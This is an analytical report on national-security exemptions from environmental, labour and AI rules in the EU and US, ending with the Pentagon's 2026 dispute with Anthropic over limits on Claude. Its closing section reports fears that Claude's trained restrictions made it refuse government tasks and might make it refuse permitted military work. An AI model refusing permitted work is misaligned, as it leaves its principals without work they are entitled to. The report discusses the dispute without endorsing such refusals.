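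The package did not create a similar exemption for persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly. Under the Stockholm Convention, a country that has accepted a ban on one of these chemicals can't later add its own exemptions. EU negotiators therefore have to raise defence needs before the parties agree to a ban. This suggests that a treaty limit on AI delegation, if drafted the same way, could prevent countries from adding exemptions later, but that defence ministries would then press harder for them during the negotiations.

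### What the EU had adopted by late 2026

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, reached a deal in June 2026. Fakti.bg's *EP decides* reports that Parliament approved all three laws by large majorities in September.

| Law | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 540 | 105 | 22 |
| Transfers of defence goods and procurement | 549 | 92 | 27 |
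| Chemicals exemptions and defence funding | 530 | 125 | 12 |

The Council adopted the package on 9 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). The permit law enters into force 20 days after publication and covers only applications made at least three months later, so no firm can use the faster procedure before late January 2027. It is too early to know how many civilian suppliers will benefit.

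None of the three laws amends the Working Time Directive, which limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, and guarantees daily and weekly rest. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Commission instead encouraged governments to use the directive's existing flexibility for defence readiness work in periods of high demand. Two union bodies, the European Trade Union Confederation and industriAll Europe, which represents manufacturing workers, called on the Commission to withdraw the idea. They argued that the directive already covered real emergencies, that collective agreements already provided for paid overtime, and that a looser reading for "defence readiness" could make excessive hours normal. They also feared that companies would misuse the defence exemption in the EU's AI Act.

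The unions had less success with a separate law, the European Defence Industry Programme, which provides €1.5 billion for the arms industry. In a letter to members of Parliament, *Urgent call to support the amendments protecting workers’ rights in EDIP* (industriAll Europe, 2025), they objected to exemptions from workers' rights in making "crisis-relevant defence products". The exemptions would apply along the whole value chain, which could include civilian suppliers of parts and materials. Parliament still approved the programme in November 2025. industriAll Europe said afterwards that the conditions for declaring a crisis were vague, referring only broadly to disruption of the internal market.

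Preparing for war was enough for the EU to widen exemptions from permit and chemicals rules, and to put some working-time exemptions into law before any crisis had begun. Arms makers and their suppliers could use the working-time exemptions only if officials declared a supply crisis, but governments can use the wider chemicals exemption without declaring anything.

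## American security exemptions for civilian industries, 2025–2026

While the EU was rewriting its laws to widen defence exemptions, the United States used exemptions that had been in two of its environmental laws for decades. In 2025 Donald Trump cited national security to exempt more than 180 power stations, chemical works and other plants from new limits on toxic air pollution. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a committee of officials exempted oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico from a central protection for endangered species.

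The air rules mainly protect people who live near industrial plants, and the species rules protect wildlife. Neither law is a labour law, but both impose costs on civilian firms for the benefit of others, and officials can lift both on grounds of national security.

### Two conditions in the Clean Air Act

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers 188 hazardous air pollutants, including mercury, benzene and ethylene oxide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set the strictest limits it considers achievable for each industry, taking cost into account, and review them as technology improves. A plant that needs more time to install equipment can usually get one extra year. While EPA reconsiders a rule, it can suspend the rule for no more than three months.

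Section 112(i)(4) separately lets the president exempt "any stationary source", meaning any fixed plant, for up to two years. Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which began one of the lawsuits over the exemptions, sets out the two conditions. The president must determine that the technology to implement the standard is not available and that the exemption is in "the national security interests of the United States". He can renew the exemption for up to two more years at a time.

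The power doesn't depend on a war, a declared emergency or a military contract, whereas Britain's factory law of 1901 required a contractor to be working for the Crown. The American clause relies on the technology condition to keep exemptions rare. In principle that condition should keep them rare, because EPA is supposed to set limits that plants can achieve. No president used the power in the first 55 years of the Clean Air Act, even during the several wars the country fought.

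### Exemption by email

On 12 March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider dozens of environmental rules and invited plants to request presidential exemptions from some of them. Later that month it set up an email address for the requests, which were due by 31 March. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* lists nine rules, all from 2024, and describes the exemptions as applying "while EPA reconsiders these rules". A company only had to explain why the technology needed to comply was unavailable and why an exemption would serve national security.

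ProPublica's *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (2026) draws on at least 3,000 pages of the resulting emails. The owner of a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin wrote that low compliance costs were important for the country's security. Trump approved the exemption 11 days later. Formosa Plastics argued that its Louisiana plant mattered to national security because its plastic goes into products such as blood bags. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan said the new rule would cost its Arizona copper smelter hundreds of millions of dollars and barely reduce emissions.

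Two trade groups asked for a blanket exemption for about 640 member companies, but the administration required each company to apply for itself. New York had required the same of its manufacturers in 1942, but its officials examined each case and refused or cut back some requests. In 2025, few companies seem to have been refused. EPA has said that it only forwarded the emails to the White House and played no part in the decisions, so the agency that knew which equipment was available did not advise on that question. According to *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute*, by the Environmental Defense Fund (one of the groups suing), senior political appointees who had worked for industry played a central role in designing the process.

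The proclamations contain mistakes that a closer review would probably have caught. One listed a Louisiana plant as being in Alabama and also exempted an Alabama plant that may not exist.

### Which industries received exemptions

Trump issued seven proclamations between April and November 2025. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, by a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is also suing, gives the fullest breakdown. Inside Climate News' *Gulf South Residents and Green Groups Sue Trump and EPA* gives the total number of chemical plants under the rule, and Truthout's *New Lawsuit Challenges Trump's Exemptions for Polluters* gives the number of sterilisers, which use ethylene oxide gas on medical equipment.

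| Industry | Exempted in 2025 | Facilities | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | April and July | 71 | About a third |
| Chemical manufacturing | July | 50 of 217 | 23% |
| Medical sterilisation | July | About 40 of 90 | About 45% |
| Taconite (low-grade iron ore) processing | July | All | 100% |
| Copper smelting | October | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Coke ovens | November | 11 of 11 | 100% |

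Trump exempted 20 more chemical plants in July 2026, bringing the industry's total to 70, or nearly a third of its plants. By mid-July, ProPublica had counted about 200 exempt facilities across all industries. The administration has not published decisions on plants that make tyres, lime, or iron and steel, although the EPA had also invited them to apply.

The exemptions covered most of the activity regulated by the new standards for coke ovens and taconite. Most coal and chemical plants still had to comply with their new standards, at least formally. Because the exemptions mostly covered the 2024 revisions, exempt plants remained subject to any older limits that applied to them. Taconite plants, however, had no earlier federal limit on mercury.

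The coal figure overstates the immediate effect. Plants didn't have to meet the updated coal standard until July 2027, and EPA repealed the update in February 2026. NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* blames the exemptions for a surge in coal plant pollution in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with those dates, unless plants stopped using controls they had installed early. For coal, the exemptions mainly let owners stop preparing for the rule.

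The exemptions mattered sooner for coke ovens, because some of their deadlines had passed in July 2025 and others fell in January 2026. About 250,000 people live within a mile of the plants that had received exemptions by May 2026. More than 70 of those plants had faced formal EPA enforcement action in the previous five years for violations such as exceeding emission limits or failing to track their pollution.

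### The government's reasons

The White House says that the new standards required technology that does not exist, so critical industries could not have kept operating under them. A spokesperson argued that the rule for sterilisers would have closed plants and disrupted the supply of medical equipment. The security argument has some force for sterilisers, because a sudden loss of sterile equipment could harm the armed forces as well as civilian hospitals, but it is much weaker for a power plant that mines bitcoin.

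The case for coal also relied on a broader idea of security. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly out of concern that AI and other growing industries would not get enough electricity. On that view, almost any large power station serves national security, even if no military base uses its power.

The proclamations contain little about particular plants. Each is about a page long and declares, in nearly identical words, that the technology needed to comply does not exist "in a commercially viable form." Commercial viability is a looser test than the one in the statute, because a filter may be on sale and in use at a rival's plant yet cost more than an owner thinks their own plant can bear.

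None of these reasons depended on fighting. All seven proclamations came before the 2026 Iran war, so the administration did not need a war, declared or undeclared, to grant civilian industries a security exemption.

### What the plaintiffs argue

Community and environmental groups have brought five lawsuits. They argue that much of the technology was plainly available, because some exempt coal plants and sterilisers had already reported emissions within the new limits. Several utilities had also said publicly that they were installing the necessary controls. Other requirements hardly depended on technology, such as those for chemical plants to look for and repair leaks and to change how they did maintenance.

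The coke ovens give the plaintiffs their best evidence. Greater-Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) sets out the sequence:

1. In 2024, EPA concluded that plants could meet the new limits without new controls, mostly by changing their working practices.
2. In July 2025, EPA postponed the deadlines by two years while it reconsidered the rule. Opponents sued.
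3. On 2 October, EPA withdrew the delay. After reading the public comments, it did not believe that plants would face "significant immediate compliance challenges".
4. Six weeks later, Trump determined that the technology was not available and exempted all eleven plants.

The plaintiffs call the security finding a pretext. They say the administration wanted to suspend the rules while it worked on repealing them, although Congress had allowed such a suspension for only three months. The government could reply that EPA's October statement concerned immediate difficulties and that some deadlines were still to come, but that doesn't explain why plants needed an exemption from deadlines that had already passed.

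### The lawsuits over air pollution

The government's main argument is that courts have no power to review the president's determination. The Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in May in the chemical plant case, points out that the Clean Air Act has detailed rules on judicial review but provides none for these exemptions. The Act instead requires the president to report each exemption to Congress, which the department takes as a sign that legislators meant to supervise the power themselves. The department also describes an exemption as a "modest extension of time" that restricts nobody's rights, though people who breathe the extra pollution might disagree.

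The plaintiffs must make an old and difficult kind of claim: that an official acted entirely outside his legal authority. In 2025, the Supreme Court called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The department says the plaintiffs are really disputing facts about technology, which this kind of claim does not allow. It also says a court can't order the president to withdraw a discretionary decision, and that the groups haven't shown that 25 of the exempt plants affect their members.

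If the department is right, the two conditions would do little to limit the president, because he could meet both by declaring them met. That would be close to the power to dispense with statutes, which the English Bill of Rights denied the crown, although here Congress did provide for exemptions.

By August 2026, the courts had not settled whether the exemptions were lawful. Twelve groups brought the coal case in June 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. In September the court paused it for six months, NRDC reports, because EPA said it would finish repealing the coal rule. The exemption thus covered the plants until EPA repealed the rule through the ordinary process in February 2026, and no court had ruled on the exemption by then. Four of the five lawsuits have since been combined.

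In April 2026, two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff, introduced a bill that would require Congress to approve each exemption. Under current law, Congress only receives a report.

### Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that projects they carry out or permit won't threaten the survival of a protected species. An agency consults government biologists, and if the biologists find such a threat, the agency must change the project or get an exemption. In 1978 Congress created a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", to grant exemptions. The usual procedure involves an application, a hearing and a comparison with alternatives. By early 2026 the committee had granted only two exemptions, for a Wyoming dam in 1979 and for logging in Oregon in 1992.

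Under section 7(j) of the Act, the committee "shall" exempt any agency action if the defence secretary finds this "necessary for reasons of national security". No defence secretary had ever used the section, but on its face it gives the committee no choice once the secretary has made that finding. It has no second condition like the Clean Air Act's requirement about technology, and no two-year limit.

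Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, requested the exemption on 13 March 2026. The committee met on 31 March and approved his request unanimously in 17 minutes. Its order covers all oil and gas exploration, development and production associated with the federal offshore programme in the Gulf, which produces about 2 million barrels a day, almost 15 per cent of the country's crude oil. A law firm writing on Mondaq says companies may now ask agencies to reconsider species-protection conditions in existing permits, but advises them to wait for the courts.

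### The wartime case for drilling

Hegseth's argument depended on the war. Iran was trying to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the world's busiest oil route, and on the day of the vote the average US petrol price passed $4 a gallon for the first time since 2022. Hegseth told the committee that lawsuits by environmental groups threatened to halt Gulf production. CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* also reports the main objection, that companies had kept exploring and pumping despite the lawsuits. The administration had approved a $5 billion BP drilling project there in mid-March.

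The risk that Hegseth described was therefore a future court order, not an existing shortage of Gulf oil. A judge might have imposed restrictions, because government scientists had found in 2025 that the drilling programme was likely to harm Gulf sturgeon and several species of whales and sea turtles. But the exemption covered new exploration as well as wells that were already pumping. New exploration often takes years to produce oil, so exempting it could do little about petrol prices during the war.

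The exemption may also cause irreversible harm. The Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf, and government biologists say about 50 remain. Britain restored most of its limits on women's hours after each world war, although this could not restore the health of exhausted workers. If the whales die out during the exemption, restoring the law won't bring them back.

### The legal challenges to the Gulf exemption

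The exemption soon ended one related lawsuit. Environmental groups had asked a federal court in Maryland to reject the 2025 scientific analysis as inadequate. On 24 June 2026 Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed the case as moot, meaning it no longer had any practical purpose. Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, reported that Boardman had not yet published her reasons. The case was probably moot because the analysis served a legal duty that no longer applied to the drilling.

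Boardman did not rule on whether the exemption itself was lawful. Hegseth had requested the exemption because of lawsuits, and within three months it had ended one without any court reviewing his security finding.

Direct challenges to the exemption continued in Washington, where in mid-July the parties in NRDC's case were still arguing about which court should hear it. The committee maintained that only two federal appeals courts in the South could. NRDC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) replies that this rule applies only to exemptions granted under the usual procedure, nearly all of which the committee had skipped. It also argues that the committee had no authority to grant so broad an exemption. The word "shall" in section 7(j) supports the government's reading, but "any agency action" could mean a particular project rather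 than every present and future oil project in a region.

### Energy support under the Defense Production Act

In April and October 2026 Trump also issued determinations on energy under the Defense Production Act. Like the environmental exemptions, they invoke national defence on behalf of civilian energy companies, but they waive only the Act's usual conditions on federal financial support.

The waiver lifts limits on the government's own spending. A refinery that receives a loan under the waiver must still meet its pollution limits and obtain its permits, unless it has a separate exemption. The determinations don't show that the energy industry was exempted from any environmental law, although federal money could help build a plant whose owner later seeks such an exemption.

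### Wind farms and a coal plant in court

The administration has also invoked national security to stop energy projects. In December 2025 the Interior Department halted construction of five wind farms off the East Coast, citing classified military findings and the risk that turbines would interfere with radar. The developers sued, and by early February 2026 federal judges had allowed work on all five to resume. One objection was that the order stopped construction even though the radar problem would come from operating the turbines. Completed turbines at Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, could keep operating during the pause.

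These rulings were preliminary, so the judges did not finally decide whether the wind farms posed any danger. But they asked whether the security claim explained the order, and the Justice Department says courts may not ask that about the air exemptions.

The difference is partly legal. An agency had halted the wind farms, and federal law lets courts strike down agency decisions that lack a reasoned explanation, but that law does not cover the president's decisions. The wind developers could also point to large losses for every week of delay, whereas people who live near a chemical plant must show that the exemption is likely to harm them. Courts may therefore review a security claim more quickly and strictly when it stops a wealthy company's project than when it allows a company to pollute.

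The appeals court in Washington took a similarly strict view of emergency powers in September 2026. The Energy Department had ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open after its planned retirement in May 2025, arguing that the region risked power cuts and that data centres needed more electricity. CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* reports that three judges unanimously found "no 'emergency'" of the kind the law required and called the power a "narrow, last-resort backstop". By then the order had kept the plant running for more than a year, at a cost of about $259 million.

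The ruling left Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency in place but limited what officials could do under one statute. Under that statute's wording, the judges could check whether an emergency existed. The Clean Air Act refers only to the president's determination, so plaintiffs in cases under that act can't assume other judges will examine the facts as closely.

The government's treatment of wind power also weakens its claim that the country urgently needed every available source of energy. According to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*, by mid-August the government had committed about $4 billion to pay companies to abandon offshore wind projects that could have supplied more than 15 million homes. Officials might reply that coal plants provide steadier power, but a reason to prefer coal doesn't show that the country needed every available source.

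### The wording of the clauses and the administration's aims

The wording of both clauses made broad exemptions possible. Congress didn't limit the Clean Air Act power to defence suppliers or define "national security interests", and it let the president decide whether technology was available. Under section 7(j), a finding by one cabinet member is enough to exempt "any agency action". Congress could have required a military contract, evidence about each plant, or its own vote. But if the plaintiffs are right, the existing wording did not permit exemptions for plants that could already comply.

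Both clauses had gone unused for decades, so their wording can't explain the timing. The change was a new administration that wanted to remove the underlying rules. EPA announced its plan to reconsider the air standards on the same day it invited exemption requests. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles* notes that complete repeal had been on Trump's agenda since his first days in office.

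The administration would probably have weakened many of these rules even without section 112(i)(4). Repeal would have required public comment and a technical justification that courts could examine. The exemptions required neither and gave industry relief sooner. For coke ovens, they replaced a delay that EPA had tried to grant through its own rules and then withdrawn.

The war's influence is harder to separate from existing policy in the Gulf. Trump had made fossil fuel production a central aim of his second term well before the fighting, and he wanted to open new areas off Florida to drilling. Yet Hegseth did not use section 7(j) in 2025, when it was already available to him. The war may have persuaded officials that the oil supply was at risk, or it may have given them a stronger argument for something they already wanted.

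## Emergency clauses in AI law and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American environmental laws had been in force for decades before officials made much use of their security exemptions. Limits on AI delegation are much newer, and some of the most important have not yet taken effect, but legislators have already written security exemptions into them. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested what a government can do about limits that an AI company sets for itself.

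### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of AI practices. Its strictest rules for the uses it permits apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness, policing and border control, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to:

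- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the temptation to trust its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

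For most uses, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. A bank could let software assess loan applications as long as a competent employee could step in, although EU data protection law separately restricts some fully automated decisions. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate.

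Like California's SB 947, Article 14 helps people catch errors but doesn't stop a company from replacing most of a department with software.

### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the whole Act. The exemption applies in peace as well as war, needs no declaration and has no expiry date. It applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army.

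The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes remains covered. If an army lends a system to a civilian agency for flood relief, the civilian use must comply with the Act. The exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on the purpose of a particular system, so it is harder to stretch than Britain's "national interest" test of 1915.

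An arms maker's recruitment software is a harder case because the firm works for the army, but the software chooses welders. A regulator could reasonably decide that hiring welders isn't an exclusively military purpose. National governments have wide freedom to define their security interests, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law merely by claiming that a measure protects national security.

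### The emergency clause in Article 46

Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, such as hiring, the company does this itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, can allow a specific system into use before the assessment is finished. The company must justify its request. The permitted grounds are exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The article doesn't mention war, but several of these grounds would easily apply in one.

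Each authorisation covers one country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. The Act sets no maximum length but requires the company to finish the assessment "without undue delay". The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the government and the company and then decides whether the authorisation was justified. If not, the authority must withdraw it.

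In an urgent case, police and civil protection services may start using a system without prior permission and apply for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

The most important condition, in Article 46(3), is that an authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, which include human oversight under Article 14. A company may therefore postpone proving that people can oversee its system, but it still may not sell a system that people can't oversee. This distinction could weaken in an emergency, because an official has to reach that conclusion without a finished assessment. Still, Article 46 is much closer to New York's individual dispensations than to the war clause in the 1919 hours treaty.

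For products such as medical devices and lifts, Article 46 allows only the exceptions already in the EU law on each product.

A government that wanted a general wartime release from Article 14 would have to look beyond the AI Act. The nearest EU equivalent of a suspension clause is Article 347 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It assumes that member states may take their own measures in a war, or in serious international tension that threatens one, and requires them to consult each other so that these measures don't disrupt the internal market. The Commission or another member state can go to the Court of Justice if it thinks a government is abusing this power.

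### Postponement without an emergency

So far, companies have gained more time from an ordinary amendment than from any emergency clause. The Act's duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

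The postponed duties include human oversight (Article 14), risk management, record-keeping and the obligations on organisations that use high-risk systems. The Commission justified the delay mainly by arguing that technical standards were not ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The delay did not require anyone to declare an emergency, and it covers civilian employers and banks as well as arms makers. In late 2026 the Article 14 duty did not yet apply, so a war could not have suspended it.

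### The Council of Europe's convention and California's emergency law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires each country to ensure adequate oversight of AI systems, suited to the context and risks. This requirement is much vaguer than Article 14 of the AI Act.

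Under Article 3, a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence altogether, without these conditions. It largely lets governments decide what counts as national security or defence, so a government that classified its power grid or food supply as a national security interest could claim a broad exemption, though its other human rights obligations would still apply.

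California's SB 947 has a narrower exemption, but an older state law could also release employers from its requirements. The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor suspend "any regulatory statute" during a war emergency or a proclaimed state of emergency, if strict compliance would hinder the response. In March 2020 Governor Newsom used this power to suspend the requirement that large employers give 60 days' notice before mass layoffs, provided they gave as much notice as they could. A governor could probably suspend a requirement for human review of dismissals in the same way.

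A war overseas would not automatically give the governor this power. A war emergency requires an enemy attack on the state or the country, or a federal warning that one is likely or imminent. A state of emergency requires a disaster or extreme danger within California.

| Provision | What triggers it | What it lifts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exclusively military, defence or security purpose | The whole Act | No end date |
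| AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | The need to finish the assessment first | After a limited period |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | National security or national defence | The convention's duties | No end date |
| SB 947 exemption | Federal law or contract requiring the system for listed purposes | The Act, for those operations | When the requirement ends |
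| California Emergency Services Act | War emergency or proclaimed emergency | Any regulatory statute the governor suspends | When the emergency ends |

Of these provisions, the California power could release the most civilian employers at once, although it was not written with AI in mind. Careful wording of a newer law's military exemption would not protect that law from the California power or from New York's Defense Emergency Act of 1951.

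### "Any lawful use"

None of these laws restrains the American military's use of AI. Some limits came instead from suppliers' contracts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the agencies use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

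These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The department had not treated the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring his officials to add "any lawful use" language to every departmental contract for AI services within 180 days.

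Anthropic defended the two restrictions on different grounds. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. That argument would weaken as the technology improved. On surveillance, the company worried partly that Claude would collect more information than the user intended, but it also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written for. Greater accuracy would not remove that second objection and might strengthen it.

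The department's case was about who should decide how it used AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its restrictions only if officials called the company in real time to request them. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that elected leaders rather than companies should set the terms of war.

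An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's limits but not those set by law. Its effect therefore depends on how much the law forbids, and Congress had set few rules for military AI. If a statute had required a person to approve every lethal strike, Hegseth's instruction would not have changed that.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

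The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality of such an order would depend on what the government demanded. He distinguished priority access to Claude, removal of contract terms, and forced retraining of the model.

Priority access is the easiest demand to defend. Anthropic would have to process the government's requests before those of other customers, but the service would be the same. Officials regularly use the Act this way to buy goods and services, including software. Priority access would have left both restrictions in place, so it would not have given Hegseth what he wanted.

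Whether the government could compel the removal of contract terms is a closer question. It could argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same model sold on different terms. It could then rely on either of two powers in Title I. The first is the power to issue priority orders. The regulations normally let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The second is the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary, which seems to fit a dispute about conditions better.

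Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them, so the government would be ordering a new product. The regulations normally let companies reject orders for things they don't supply. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make firms accept such orders. Some federal agencies take the opposite view.

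Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power may favour the government, but he agrees with another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, that neither side is certain to win. Presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, so there is little precedent. Anthropic's case could also suffer because it had already given the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers. That makes it harder to argue that its terms define the product, even if it had never dropped these two restrictions.

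Forced retraining would require Anthropic to change the model itself so that it no longer refused certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine requires clear words from Congress before an agency can claim vast powers, and the Court had recently relied on it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

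The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. Those cases involved the All Writs Act, an old law that helps courts carry out their existing powers. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position. It would also face a First Amendment objection, because courts have not settled whether training a model is protected expression.

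The threat could work even without a clear legal basis. A company facing criminal penalties would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene within days. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

The Act gives presidents no general power to override other statutes, so a law requiring human oversight would presumably hold up better against it than a company's contract terms would. A priority order would release a civilian supplier from SB 947 only if the order triggered that law's security exemption, but it could easily do so.

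### From compulsion to exclusion

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The following afternoon, an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

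The administration had apparently abandoned its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that the threat conflicted with the designation, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger. The military would also keep using Claude for up to six months, and The Wall Street Journal reported that American strikes in Iran had used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban.

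Both sides accepted that the government was free to let Anthropic's contract lapse and buy from a competitor, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A designation went further because it also restricted other contractors.

In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes. Congress wrote both to protect government technology from sabotage and similar threats, but they define the risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

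| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law of 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| General wording after sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Advance notice to the company | None required | 30 days, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
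| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Before March 2026, officials had publicly used these powers only once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order applied only to intelligence contracts.

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking or planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and the department could not point to anything that made sabotage likely.

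In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. To change Claude, the company had to supply a new model, which the department and its contractors would test before deciding whether to use it. The government eventually accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but then argued that it could not trust Anthropic.

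Lin also concluded that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". Officials' later behaviour suggested little fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." In April the government discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

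The department also made procedural mistakes. The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He told Congress that none were available but did not discuss any. Lin also held that Anthropic, as an American company with substantial federal business, should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

### The Washington ruling

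The appeals court had already deferred more to the Pentagon, refusing on 8 April to pause the other designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the court agreed to hear the case quickly.

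On 25 September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse a military task that officials considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

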